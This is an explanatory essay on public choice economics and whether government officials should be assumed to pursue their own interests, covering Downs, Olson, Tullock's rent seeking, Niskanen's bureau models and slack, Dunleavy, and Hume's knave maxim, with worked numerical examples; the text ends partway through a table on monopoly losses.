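# Public choice economics and the assumption that government officials pursue their own interests

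## Public choice and its assumption about officials

Public choice uses the tools of economics to study political decisions, starting from the choices of individuals. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did most to found it, in the 1950s and 1960s, and Buchanan received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1986. Public choice economists study voters and lobbyists, but above all officials, meaning anyone who exercises public power, whether elected or appointed. The school is best known for assuming that officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. Economists use the name *Homo economicus* for this kind of person, who consistently chooses whatever best serves his or her own interests.

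### The benevolent despot

Public choice began largely as a criticism of other economists. By the middle of the twentieth century, they had drawn up a list of market failures, cases such as monopoly and pollution in which private buying and selling leaves people worse off than they could be. For each failure they worked out a tax, subsidy or regulation that would correct it, and they usually ended their analysis there. According to *The Field of Public Choice* (2003), a textbook chapter, they looked for the cheapest way to achieve low unemployment or the efficient way to build roads without asking whether the government was an autocracy or a democracy. They assumed that government would carry out whatever policy was best for the public.

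The benevolent despot model assumes that government will do as advised. Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*, suspected that economists often held this model simply because it was convenient. It lets an analyst go straight from "this outcome is bad" to "government should change it" without having to ask who would make the change or why they would make it.

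Buchanan objected mainly to how economists compared markets with governments. In *Public Choice*, a short history of the school, Buchanan (2003) recalled that they had measured real markets against an ideal and then assumed that an equally ideal government would correct the shortfall. An economist who compares real markets with real governments has to argue for intervention case by case. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* of 1986 listed among the field's important conclusions that attempts to correct market failures might create "policy failures" that were possibly just as serious.

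The charge does not fit Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist for whom later economists named corrective taxes, who saw the problem early. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he warned that public bodies may be ignorant, may give in to whichever group presses them hardest, and are open to "personal corruption by private interest". He did not conclude that government should keep out. He thought that English government had become much more honest over the previous century, and that expert commissions with long terms, sheltered from elections, could avoid most of the trouble. An article from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) accordingly criticizes Pigou's followers, but not Pigou himself, for assuming a benevolent despot. That seems fair, although public choice economists would object that sheltering the commissioners from voters does not determine what the commissioners want.

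### From Wicksell to *The Calculus of Consent*

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that a parliamentary majority will tend to pass measures that benefit its own constituents and leave the minority to pay. He judged most legislators to be exactly as public-spirited as the people who elected them (quoted in Munger's Econlib essay, 2026). He proposed moving the voting rule towards unanimity, reasoning that a project everyone accepts must leave everyone better off. He knew that requiring full unanimity would produce deadlock, because any one person could hold out, so in practice he suggested majorities of five-sixths. Few English-speaking economists knew of this work until Buchanan came across it in 1948 and translated it.

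In the same years, two other economists, Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow, found that majority voting can produce cycles, a flaw that has nothing to do with anyone's motives. Black was studying committees, and Arrow was asking whether individual rankings can be combined into a coherent social ranking. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so the voting never settles. Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, generalised the problem by showing that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless one restricts what people may prefer. Many readers took this as bad news for democracy. Buchanan worried less about cycles, which give today's losers another chance to win, than about lasting majorities.

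Anthony Downs then addressed motives directly in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), where he modelled parties as seeking votes the way firms seek profit. Tullock joined Buchanan at the University of Virginia in 1958 and published a paper the next year about farmers who each want a local road repaired at the whole community's expense. Coalitions of these farmers approve too much repair on all the roads, and every farmer helps pay for it.

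Out of this came Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, who separated two levels of decision. Ordinary politics is the business of passing laws and budgets. Constitutional rules fix how people will make those later decisions and what officials may do. A biographical entry, Econlib's *James M. Buchanan*, compares the two to playing a game and setting its rules. The separation let Buchanan and Tullock keep something of Wicksell: people might reasonably accept being outvoted on particular laws if they had all had reason to agree to the rules of voting. (The word "constitutional" describes the job that a rule does. A city's standing rules for awarding contracts are constitutional in this sense, whatever the lawyers call them.)

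In April 1963 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gathered economists, political scientists and sociologists in Charlottesville. The group first called itself the Committee on Non-Market Decision-Making, but nobody liked the name, and after several meetings it became the Public Choice Society. In 1967 Tullock began a line of work on what Anne Krueger, in 1974, named rent seeking. The term means spending resources to obtain a privilege from government instead of producing something of value. When five firms lobby for one monopoly licence, four get nothing for their money, and the winner's spending on lobbying produces nothing of value either.

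The public choice school has a reputation for being conservative or libertarian. In her encyclopedia entry *Public Choice Theory*, Shaw calls this partly correct, but says that Mancur Olson, one of the school's leading figures, believed in strong government.

### What the school presupposes

Buchanan put three presuppositions at the core of the programme. The first is methodological individualism, the idea that only individuals choose. An explanation of a public decision must therefore identify the people who made it. "The government raised taxes" is shorthand for a committee chair who let a bill through, members who voted for it and an agency that will collect the money. The second is rational choice, the idea that people have aims and pick what serves them. The third is politics as exchange, the idea that people act collectively for the same reason they trade, because each expects to gain.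 Buchanan and Tullock illustrated this with Crusoe and Friday, who swap fish for coconuts and also gain by building one fortress together, since one is enough to protect both.

None of these three requires officials to be selfish. The assumption of selfishness comes from a further principle, behavioural symmetry, under which economists must use the same model of motives for people in markets and people in government. Many economists already assumed *Homo economicus* in shops and firms, so under symmetry they must either assume it in ministries too or drop it in both places.

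Assuming the same motives in both sectors makes it possible to compare them fairly. If an economist models the managers of a private water company as greedy and those of a public one as devoted, the public company will come out ahead because of that assumption, and the comparison will reveal nothing about public ownership. If the managers do behave differently, the economist should look first at what each job rewards and punishes. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in the Mercatus Center's introduction to a volume of such lectures, Buchanan said that markets and politics differ in the conditions under which people pursue their interests, not in the interests themselves.

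Symmetry does not by itself show that officials are self-interested, as Brennan and Buchanan grant. An economist could assume generous motives in both markets and politics. Munger reads the principle as saying that motives are mixed in the market and stay mixed in public office. The founders did not apply symmetry strictly. In 1962 they thought that narrowly selfish motives probably weighed more in markets than in politics, and Buchanan repeated four decades later that the economic model loses some of its predictive power in political settings. The principle is therefore best taken as a starting presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever thinks that people change when they take public office. They may well change, since a profession can train its members and some jobs attract unusual people, but whether they do is an empirical question.

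### Four claims under one name

"Officials pursue their own interests" can mean at least four things:

1. Officials maximise whatever they happen to value.
2. Officials mainly pursue money, power and re-election.
3. Officials' interests differ from the public's in some respects.
4. Those who write rules should write them as if officials mainly pursued money, power and re-election.

Much of the disagreement over public choice comes from switching between these, so it helps to use a single example. Suppose a city has to repair a bridge, and its director of works must choose between two firms that would do equally good work. One bids $10 million and the other $12 million. The owner of the more expensive firm has let the director know that he will need a well-paid adviser in two years, when she plans to retire.

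The assumption that the director maximises whatever she values cannot predict which firm gets the contract, because nearly any award fits it. Her choice of the cheaper firm can be explained by her valuing her duty or a quiet conscience, and her choice of the more expensive one by her valuing the job. Buchanan himself described utility maximisation in this general form as relatively empty of empirical content, though it does require her choices to be consistent with one another. It also allows for unselfish officials, since the individual in Buchanan and Tullock's basic model may be an egoist, an altruist or any mixture of the two.

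The claim that she mainly pursues money, power and re-election does yield predictions. The better the retirement job, the more often directors in her position should choose the more expensive firm. A law against taking jobs with former contractors should shift awards back towards the cheaper firm. The claim is about officials on average, so a single award would prove little, but a few hundred awards from before and after such a law would be informative. In *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, the third chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) thought that to get testable hypotheses about results, one had to assume that people on average choose more over less, and define "more" as something measurable, in their case economic position.

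This claim has a stronger and a weaker version. Shughart's Econlib entry on public choice says people are "guided chiefly" by self-interest, and Shaw also makes it their main motive. In a passage from his Nobel lecture, reprinted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017), Buchanan required only that economic self-interest be one of the things a person values, and said explicitly that it need not dominate. A director who would turn down a modest retirement job but waver over a lavish one fits Buchanan's version but does not support Shaw's. A finding that officials respond to incentives therefore supports the weaker version but may not support the stronger one.

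The list of motives is also something of a composite. The pursuit of votes comes from Downs. Buchanan and Tullock rejected the pursuit of power as the basis of their theory because one person's power over another is the other's loss, and they wanted to treat politics as an activity from which everybody could gain. They allowed that the assumption that people seek power could be useful for studying how politicians fight for office.

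Even if the director is perfectly honest and doesn't want the retirement job, her interests can differ from the residents'. She may prefer the more expensive firm because it never troubles her with paperwork, or because it trains apprentices and she cares about apprentices more than the taxpayers do. Neither motive is greedy, and the second is to her credit. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has better information and possibly different aims. Here the residents are the principal, and they cannot check as easily as the director can whether the extra $2 million bought anything. Brennan and Buchanan thought it absurd to deny that people's interests conflict. They are surely right, but the claim is too obvious to be of much use unless we also know how far the interests diverge and over which decisions.

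The last claim is advice to whoever writes the city's rules. The council might require sealed bids, published scores, a second signature and a waiting period before any official joins a contractor, even if every councillor trusts the director. This follows the worst-case assumption, which is to design rules as if officials were self-interested, whether or not most of them are. The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who advised constitution-makers to suppose every man a knave, his word for a person who acts only from private interest. Proving that the director is honest does not refute the advice, but showing that the rules do more harm than good would. For instance, they might stop an honest director from choosing the more expensive firm when she knew it was better.

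Critics tend to attack the claim that officials pursue money, power and re-election by pointing to officials who plainly act from duty. A defender can truthfully reply that those officials valued duty, but this replaces a testable claim with a nearly empty one. Brennan and Buchanan, themselves public choice economists, noticed this move among defenders, writing that the critic of *Homo economicus* may find that "his quarry has disappeared, only to reemerge in another guise". It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, starting from the truism that interests differ and ending up talking as though officials could be bought.

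### Two ways of defending the assumption

In 1962 Buchanan and Tullock wrote that "the ultimate defense of the economic-individualist behavioral assumption must be empirical." They asked sceptical readers to check the assumption's implications against what they knew of real political institutions before judging it. They also argued that moral restraint is scarce and that institutions should use it sparingly.

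By 1985 Buchanan was arguing differently. He and Brennan called their defence of *Homo economicus* "basically methodological rather than empirical". They admitted that, as a general explanation of behaviour, it struggles to account for people who vote in large electorates, volunteer to defend their country or pay income tax voluntarily. They did not think they had to solve these puzzles, because they were comparing sets of rules, and for that they needed only a "useful fiction".

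The two positions are compatible, since the earlier one concerns explaining what officials do and the later one concerns choosing rules for them. Evidence that most directors of works ignore offers of retirement jobs would seriously weaken the testable claim of 1962, but it would weaken the advice of 1985 much less. It would still matter to that advice, because Brennan and Buchanan accept that the value of rules which channel self-interest depends on how much self-interest there is. In a city where nearly every director would have picked the cheaper firm anyway, the sealed bids and the waiting period achieve very little.

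## The case that officials serve themselves

The claim that officials mainly pursue money, power and re-election rests on a few models that economists and political scientists built between the 1950s and the 1990s. The modeller puts a self-interested person in a particular position, such as party leader or head of a bureau, and works out what that person would do and who would be worse off as a result. The models do not all lead to the same conclusions, because self-interested officials might want different things.

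### Politicians who want to win

Anthony Downs assumed that politicians want office for its income, prestige and power, and that they choose policies to win it. Suppose five voters' favourite tax rates are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45 per cent, and each voter prefers whichever proposed rate is closer to his or her favourite. If one party proposes 15 per cent and its rival proposes 30, the first party wins by three votes to two because the middle voter prefers 15. The rival can then win by moving to 24, which is closer to the middle voter's 20. The parties keep adjusting until both propose 20, because no other rate can beat it. Economists call this the median voter theorem. In *The Public Choice Revolution* (2004), the economist Pierre Lemieux uses it to explain why the platforms of two-party systems look so similar.

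So far, self-interest works fairly well. Both party leaders end up offering the middle voter exactly what she wants, even if neither cares about her. The first problem is how much voters know.

A single vote changes the result only if it makes or breaks a tie. According to Lemieux, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 when there are 1,000 other voters and each is equally likely to choose either candidate. With 100 million other voters, it is about 1 in 17,000. If the better candidate's victory is worth $1,000 to a voter, her vote is then worth about six cents, and she has no financial reason to spend an evening working out which candidate is better. Economists call such a voter rationally ignorant. Lemieux also calculates that if the electorate leans 51 to 49, the chance shrinks to something like one in a number with 8,700 digits. The conclusion holds without that figure, which deserves little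 weight because nobody knows the lean so exactly before an election.

The argument depends on the voter counting only her own gain. If she cares about her 100 million fellow citizens, a 1-in-17,000 chance of helping all of them may well justify an evening's reading. The six-cent calculation also can't explain why so many people vote. The usual explanation is that they enjoy expressing an opinion or feel a duty to vote, but someone who votes out of duty may still not read the budget documents.

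Lemieux concludes that politicians can, to some extent, break their promises and follow their own ideological preferences. The economist Donald Wittman replied that rival politicians have every reason to expose them. Politicians who control the order of votes have even more freedom to follow their own preferences. In a voting cycle like those Black and Arrow studied, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a committee chair can decide the outcome while following majority rule at every step. A chair who wants A puts B against C first, and then puts the winner, B, against A. A chair who wants C puts A against B first, and then puts the winner, A, against C.

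### Small groups and large ones

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often will not organise to pursue it, and that whether they do depends largely on the size of the group. Before the 1960s, many political scientists had assumed that they would.

A tariff might cost each of 100 million households $3 a year and bring each of ten producers $20 million a year. The households would lose $300 million in total and the producers would gain $200 million, so a well-informed majority would vote the tariff down. But a household that campaigns against it can save at most $3 a year, and would save the same amount if others did the campaigning. Most households will therefore leave it to others, and few will even find out that the tariff exists. If a $5 million campaign would keep the tariff in place, any one producer would gain by paying for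 all of it. A politician who wants to stay in office hears from ten producers who know the tariff in detail and can fund her next election, and almost nothing from everyone else.

A legislator may also trade votes. Lemieux cites evidence that members of Congress from peanut-farming districts supported measures for sugar farmers, and that members from sugar-farming districts then supported measures for peanut farmers in return. Neither group could have won a majority on its own.

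Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they either offer members something outsiders cannot have, such as cheap insurance or a professional journal, or make membership compulsory, as some trade unions have done. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, observed that old people in the United States, a large group, had become well organised and obtained large transfers from the federal government. Group size is therefore not enough to predict who will win. One also has to know what holds each group together, which is much easier to find out after a group has succeeded than before.

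### What the contest for a privilege costs

The tariff in this example takes $100 million more from households than it gives to producers. Gordon Tullock pointed out that some or all of the $200 million the producers receive may also be wasted.

The same small model can be used for competing firms and government bureaus. Suppose buyers value Q units of refuse collection at 100Q − Q² dollars, and each unit costs $60 to supply. An extra unit is worth 100 − 2Q dollars, which falls as the quantity rises. Competing firms would sell at cost, and buyers would take 20 units, because at that point an extra unit is worth $60. Those 20 units are worth $1,600 and cost $1,200, for a net gain of $400.

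A monopoly would charge $80 instead and sell 10 units. It would make a profit of $200, and buyers would keep a gain of $100. The remaining $100 would be lost, because nobody would collect the other ten units of refuse even though collecting them would be worth more than it costs. Economists before Tullock counted only this lost $100 as the social cost of monopoly. They treated the $200 profit as a transfer from buyers to owners that destroyed nothing.

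When economists first measured the lost part in real economies, they found it was tiny. Arnold Harberger put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 per cent of national product, using figures for 1929. Tullock opened his 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, with Robert Mundell's warning that unless theorists re-examined their tools, somebody would conclude that economics no longer mattered. Harvey Leibenstein had suggested that monopolists are lazy and let their costs rise. Tullock doubted this, because owners keep whatever they save.

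Tullock's own explanation was that firms spend money to get and keep their monopolies. If a firm can secure a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99, it will do so. Its accounts will then show a profit of only $1, so an economist who looks only at them will think the monopoly hardly matters. Tullock compared this with theft. A stolen wallet is only a transfer, but thieves use time and tools to steal, and owners spend money on locks. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, says more generally that transfers become social costs when people use up real resources to capture them.

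In the refuse example, firms would be willing to spend up to $200 to win the monopoly. Spending that much would raise the total loss from $100 to $300. How much they spend depends on how the contest works. Tullock later analysed a simple contest in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal firms would together spend half the prize's value, and five would spend four-fifths of it, or $160 here. Tullock also came to wonder why real firms seem to spend so little on lobbying compared with what they win. The full value of the privilege is therefore better treated as a limit the waste can approach than as an estimate of the waste.

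Economists were slow to accept the idea. Tullock recalled that two journals rejected his article as wrong and a third rejected it as already well known.

The theory also gives officials a motive of their own, because an official who can grant a monopoly or other privilege can sell it. Anne Krueger studied import licences in India and Turkey, and reasoned that the profit from a licence goes either to the firm that obtains it or to the administrator who takes a bribe for it. In the bridge example, if the two firms have the same costs, the $12 million bid contains $2 million of extra profit, and the owner can afford to offer the director of works a retirement job worth up to that much. The job or bribe is only a transfer. But if a post regularly brings such offers, people will compete for it, and whatever they spend on examinations, party work or patrons to win it is a cost, just as lobbying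 is.

### Niskanen's bureau

A government bureau can also hold this privilege, since it is often the only supplier of what it produces. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked as an analyst in the US Department of Defense, asked how the head of a bureau would use that position.

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that the head of a bureau tries to get the largest possible budget. He listed what a bureau head might want: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, a bureau that is easy to manage and the ability to make changes. He argued that all of these increase with the budget. Niskanen thought the assumption should also fit people who care little about money and want to make changes in the public interest. He remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had greatly increased their bureaus' budgets.

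His other assumption is that a bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, whereas a shop sells by the unit and its customers stop buying when the next unit is no longer worth its price. If the legislature can only take the offer or leave it, the head of the bureau can ask for as much as the whole programme is worth. Niskanen credited Tullock with this insight. It closely resembles the committee chair's trick, since in both cases an official gains power by deciding which options others may choose between.

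Now suppose a public bureau collects the refuse. The legislature values Q units at 100Q − Q², and each unit costs 60, as before. If the legislature knew the cost, it would order 20 units, worth 1,600, and pay 1,200, so the public would gain 400. But only the bureau knows the cost. Its head can claim that collecting less refuse would hardly save any money, and can quote a price above 1,600 for 20 units, which is more than they are worth. He then offers 40 units for 2,400. The legislature values them at 4,000 − 1,600 = 2,400, so it has no reason to refuse. He cannot go further, because 41 units would cost 2,460 and the legislature values them at only 2,419.

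The bureau spends all of the 2,400 on collecting refuse, and nobody steals or idles, so an auditor looking for waste will not find any. The loss comes from collecting too much refuse. Units 21 to 40 cost 1,200 but are worth only 800, and that loss of 400 cancels the entire gain from the first 20.

Whenever unit costs are constant and the budget just covers them, as here, the bureau produces twice the efficient amount. Niskanen also worked through a case with rising costs, in which a competitive industry produced 100 units, a private monopoly 50 and a bureau about 167. He concluded that replacing a monopoly with a bureau solves nothing, since the monopoly supplies too little and the bureau too much. He expected the gains to go to the bureau's suppliers, who can charge more when the bureau buys more, and expected them to help the bureau campaign for larger budgets. These suppliers are often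 the kind of small group that Olson described.

The result changes if costs are low enough, for example if a unit costs 40 instead of 60. The legislature places no value on units beyond the 50th, so the largest budget the bureau can obtain is 2,500, for 50 units that cost 2,000 to collect. Niskanen called the other 500 "fat", and the head of the bureau has no incentive to find out about it, let alone report it. This let Niskanen explain why bureaus both try hard to cut costs and waste huge amounts of money, which had puzzled Tullock. New bureaus, and bureaus whose costs have risen, can expand only by saving, while older bureaus and those facing a rapid rise in demand "couldn't care less" about saving.

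All of this assumes that the legislature knows nothing about costs and cannot bargain. Real legislatures have audit offices and can compare one city's refuse collection with another's. In *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, an obituary of Niskanen, Weimer (2013) explains that Niskanen accepted that when the legislature acts as a single bargainer, the result depends on how it and the bureau bargain. Output in the example could then be anywhere between 20 and 40. Niskanen's proposed remedies would strengthen the legislature's position: letting bureaus compete for each other's work, paying senior staff more when they deliver the same output on a smaller budget, and contracting the work out to private firms.

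### Slack instead of size

Gary Miller and Terry Moe wrote in 1983 that critics had mostly attacked Niskanen's assumption about officials' motives. Miller and Moe reported that many of these critics thought officials might want slack (money in the budget beyond what the work requires) as well as, or instead of, a large budget.

In *Contra Niskanen*, the economist David Friedman compares two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but has to spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has a budget of $1 million and doesn't have to do anything. Most people would rather be Bernie. Friedman concludes that officials should maximise what he calls the surplus, the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of producing what the bureau has promised.

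In the refuse example, this difference is 100Q − Q² − 60Q, or 40Q − Q², which is largest when Q is 20. The bureau's head therefore offers the efficient 20 units and asks for the full 1,600 they are worth. He spends 1,200 on refuse and has 400 left.

| | Output | Value to the legislature | Budget | Lowest cost | Slack | Gain left for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature knows the cost | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 400 |
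| Bureau maximises its budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Bureau maximises slack | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 | 0 |

The public does equally badly under both kinds of bureau, but budget maximisation destroys the 400, while slack maximisation transfers it to the officials. They probably value it at less than 400, because civil service rules stop them from taking it as income. They take it instead as comfortable offices, conferences in pleasant places and an easier working day, and a dollar spent that way is usually worth less to them than a dollar of pay. If people also compete for these comfortable jobs, Tullock's argument applies and more of the 400 disappears.

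Friedman says that he had made this argument on his blog twenty years earlier and that a quick search had not turned up anyone else who had made it. He ends the shorter version, *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, by asking whether others had proposed the same change. Migué and Bélanger (1974) had already included slack among the official's aims in *Toward a general theory of managerial discretion*. Weimer, who attended Niskanen's evening seminars at the time, recalls that Niskanen was also troubled by his own model. In its most common case, it implied that bureaus produce too much but do so at the lowest possible cost, which was not what he had seen in government. Drawing on Migué and Bélanger, Niskanen published a revised version in 1975, in which officials care about income and perquisites. Both depend partly on what he called the discretionary budget, which is the budget minus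 the minimum cost of the output and is the same as Friedman's surplus.

The older versions are also more general than Friedman's. *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time* (Wyckoff 1990) describes the official in Migué and Bélanger's model as having to trade slack against budget. In the refuse example, going from 20 units to 25 raises the budget from 1,600 to 1,875 and reduces slack only from 400 to 375, so an official who cares even a little about size will produce more than the efficient amount. Near 40 units, each dollar of budget the official gives up adds about two dollars of slack. Most officials who value both would choose a point in between, where the bureau is too large and also has slack. Friedman's Bernie and Niskanen's original budget-maximiser are the two ends of the range.

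Wyckoff also predicted how bureaus would change over time. He argued that as a country grows richer, its legislature becomes more tolerant of slack relative to size. Slack is a small part of the total, so it can grow by a large percentage without much objection. In his example, it is easier to give the military chiefs a ten per cent pay rise than to add ten per cent to the Pentagon's budget. He therefore expected modern federal departments to maximise slack. John Cullis and Philip Jones had reached the opposite conclusion in 1984. They assumed that officials maximise budgets, and reasoned that public services grow steadily more expensive relative to other goods, which eliminates slack. Both conclusions are theoretical predictions rather than findings about actual bureaus. Wyckoff's also depends on officials' tastes changing little as their opportunities grow, and he limited it to departments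 without close substitutes.

### Officials who reshape their bureaus

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials care more about their daily work than about the size of their budgets or the slack in them. They like advising ministers on policy and working in small groups close to the centre of power, and they dislike running large offices full of routine work. Much of a department's budget also passes to other people, so senior officials gain little from that money.

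If that is right, an official may accept a budget cut, or even help bring one about, as long as it removes the dull work. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping. Officials can do it by reorganising the department, changing how staff work, redefining relations with outside bodies, competing with other bureaus for attractive tasks, or passing troublesome tasks to others. This would explain why senior British officials in the 1980s put up so little resistance to ministers who wanted to shrink their departments, which is hard to explain with Niskanen's original model.

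The Next Steps programme was the obvious place to test the idea. From 1988, the British government used it to move routine work, such as paying benefits, into separate agencies with their own chief executives. In *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) drew three predictions from Dunleavy's model: senior officials would prefer advising to managing, would have encouraged the new agencies, and would have ended up with less managing to do. Between 1996 and 1998, the researchers interviewed 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments.

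None of the predictions matched the evidence well. Some officials enjoyed management, and politicians had done more than officials to create the agencies. The permanent secretary, the top official in a department, was mostly a manager, while people several grades below did the detailed policy work. After the reform, senior officials did more management than before.

Interviews are weak evidence about motives. An official who had pushed for the agencies to improve his own working life would have good reason to say that the minister had insisted on them. Dunleavy relied on budget figures and interviewed no one. Marsh and colleagues quote Milton Friedman (David's father), who thought that asking businessmen to explain their decisions was about as useful as asking eighty-year-olds to explain their long lives. The finding about what permanent secretaries do is more damaging to Dunleavy's argument,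 and it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about motives. If promotion takes people away from policy work, either ambitious officials want that work less than Dunleavy supposed or they want rank more. This does not refute the broader suggestion that officials care about the kind of work they do and will sometimes give up money for it.

### Telling the models apart

In the models of bureaus, a self-interested official with private information leaves the public worse off, so evidence of a bad result does not help to choose between them. The models differ in unit cost and output. In the refuse example, the budget-maximising bureau spends 60 per unit, the same as an efficient private firm, but collects twice as much refuse as it should. The slack-maximising bureau collects the right amount but spends 80 per unit. High unit costs therefore suggest slack, while low unit costs with very generous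 provision suggest budget maximisation.

An audit that reveals the true cost would distinguish the two bureaus more clearly. Once the legislature knows that a unit costs 60, it will order 20 units for 1,200 from either bureau. The budget-maximiser's output and budget then both fall by half, while the slack-maximiser's budget shrinks but its output stays the same.

Friedman suggests looking at how officials use the slack. If they take it as leisure, they should produce less per hour than private employees who do similar work, whereas Niskanen's original bureau would get as much work as it could from every hour to justify a bigger budget. A test of Dunleavy's model is how senior officials respond when someone proposes to take routine work away from them. A budget-maximiser should fight the proposal, and a bureau-shaper should welcome it. A slack-maximiser's response should depend on whether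 the spare money is in the routine work.

Bureaus are hard to compare with private firms, and Weimer calls the record of tests mixed. Niskanen proposed matching public hospitals, police and refuse services with private ones. He warned that some private suppliers behave much like bureaus, and that even the possibility of private competition may restrain a bureau. The Department of Defense has no private counterpart, so a researcher would have to compare it with its own past or with another country's forces. Friedman adds that employees of private organisations may also enjoy slack.

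Even if a bureau clearly maximises its budget, its head may not be selfish. Someone who sincerely believes that the city needs more refuse collection will ask for 40 units as eagerly as someone who wants a bigger office. Niskanen later acknowledged that such people exist and, according to Weimer, called himself a zealot for efficiency during his years in government. One way to distinguish sincere officials from selfish ones would be to offer the extra money to a rival bureau that could collect more refuse with it, which a sincere official should accept and a selfish one should oppose.

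## The case for writing rules as if officials were self-interested

The worst-case assumption is advice about writing rules, so it needs a different defence from the models of parties and bureaus. Those models fail if officials want something other than votes, budgets or slack. The assumption's best-known advocate thought it was untrue as a description of people.

### Hume's maxim

In his early 1740s essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume accepted the maxim that in designing a government, every man "ought to be supposed a knave". Without this precaution, he thought, only their rulers' goodwill would protect people's liberty and property, and that was no security at all. Alexander Hamilton, who co-wrote the *Federalist Papers* (1787–88) in defence of the draft US Constitution, later took the maxim from Hume. But Hume also found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics,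 which is false in fact", and he gave two reasons for keeping it anyway.

One argument, from Hume, is that people behave well partly because others will think badly of them if they don't, but that this check mostly disappears when many people act together. A politician who does something shabby for his party can count on the party's approval, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents' complaints. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, explain this by saying that members of a party share a reputation, so each bears only a fraction of the disgrace he causes, such as a two-hundredth in a party of 200.

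Hume's other reason is that if self-interest sways 51 members of an assembly of 100, the assembly will act as if self-interest swayed all of them. This is correct, but by the same logic, if only 49 members are self-interested, the other 51 can outvote them every time, and the assembly will act as if none were. Hume's argument therefore needs the self-interested to be in the majority. He asserted in passing that they always will be, but offered no evidence.

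The argument about reputation doesn't depend on a majority, but it fits parties and assemblies better than a director of works who alone awards a contract and takes the blame for it.

### Symmetry and the builder's contract

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, Brennan and Buchanan gave five arguments for the worst-case assumption. The first was behavioural symmetry, which they said requires assuming that people have the same motives under any two sets of rules being compared, not only when comparing markets with government.

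Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, objected that rules can affect who takes a job and what they want once they are in it. A monastic order that demands a vow of poverty presumably attracts different people from one that does not. Brennan and Buchanan knew this but set it aside, because economists explain behaviour by changes in costs and not by changes in taste. That may be a reasonable way for academics to divide their work, but it gives a city no reason to expect its rules to leave its officials' motives unchanged. Kornhauser also pointed out that one set of rules may do better with selfish officials and another with generous ones. In that case, even if the same motives are assumed under both sets, the choice between them depends on which motives those are.

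The argument for assuming that officials are self-interested compares constitutional rules to a contract for building a house. A customer who is about to pay a builder a large advance first asks about his reputation, and would not hire him if he seemed likely to cheat. Even if she trusts the builder she chooses, she may have a lawyer draft the contract as if the builder were a rogue. This is consistent with trusting him, since the contract only matters if he tries to cheat. Brennan and Buchanan thought that constitutional rules serve the same purpose. We can only test how well a set of rules turns private interest to public use by supposing that people have private interests and act on them. Supposing that people are naturally cooperative would assume the problem away.

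The comparison explains what to put into a contract once somebody has decided to have one, but not how long the contract should be. Brennan and Buchanan acknowledged that whether to draw up a formal contract at all depends on what it costs.

People who favour rules designed for knaves tend to assume that such rules won't harm the virtuous, but Kornhauser offered counterexamples. A butcher who gives meat away out of kindness upsets the market, because meat prices no longer reflect what meat costs to produce. Kornhauser also cited a model by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which a panel of expert judges decides a case. If the judges care only about being on the winning side, no voting procedure guarantees the best result. If they care only about getting the case right, the voting can settle into more than one stable pattern, at least one of them bad. If they care about both, there is a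 procedure that reliably gives the best result.

These cases show that rules written for selfish officials can work badly when applied to virtuous ones, but not that this is common. For example, a waiting period before officials may join a contractor has very little effect on an honest director if she never wanted to work for one.

### Harm that grows faster than misconduct

Brennan and Buchanan rely most on an argument about averages. They argued that if most officials behave fairly well and a few behave badly, judging a set of rules by how the average official would behave under it understates the harm. They used monopoly to show why.

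Suppose, for example, that each of many towns has a single ferry company. People in each town will buy Q crossings a day at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars, and each crossing costs $20 to provide. A company that charged $20 would sell 80 crossings a day. A company that maximises its profit charges $60 and sells 40. People value the 40 lost crossings at between $20 and $60 each, which is on average $20 more than they cost to provide, so the town loses 40 × $20 = $800 a day.

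Suppose, as Brennan and Buchanan did, that half of the monopolists exploit their position fully and the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. The expected loss per town is half of $800, or $400. An analyst who models only the average monopolist would assume a company that charges $40 and sells 60 crossings. That is 20 too few, and the missing crossings would have been worth an average of $10 more than they cost. The analyst would therefore predict a loss of $200, half the true figure.

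The error grows as exploitation becomes rarer. If one company in ten exploits its position, the expected loss is $80. The average company now charges $24 and sells 76 crossings, so the model predicts a loss of only $8.

| Share of companies that exploit | True expected loss | Loss predicted from the average company | Loss predicted if all exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 400 | 200 | 800 |
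| One in ten | 80 | 8 | 800 |

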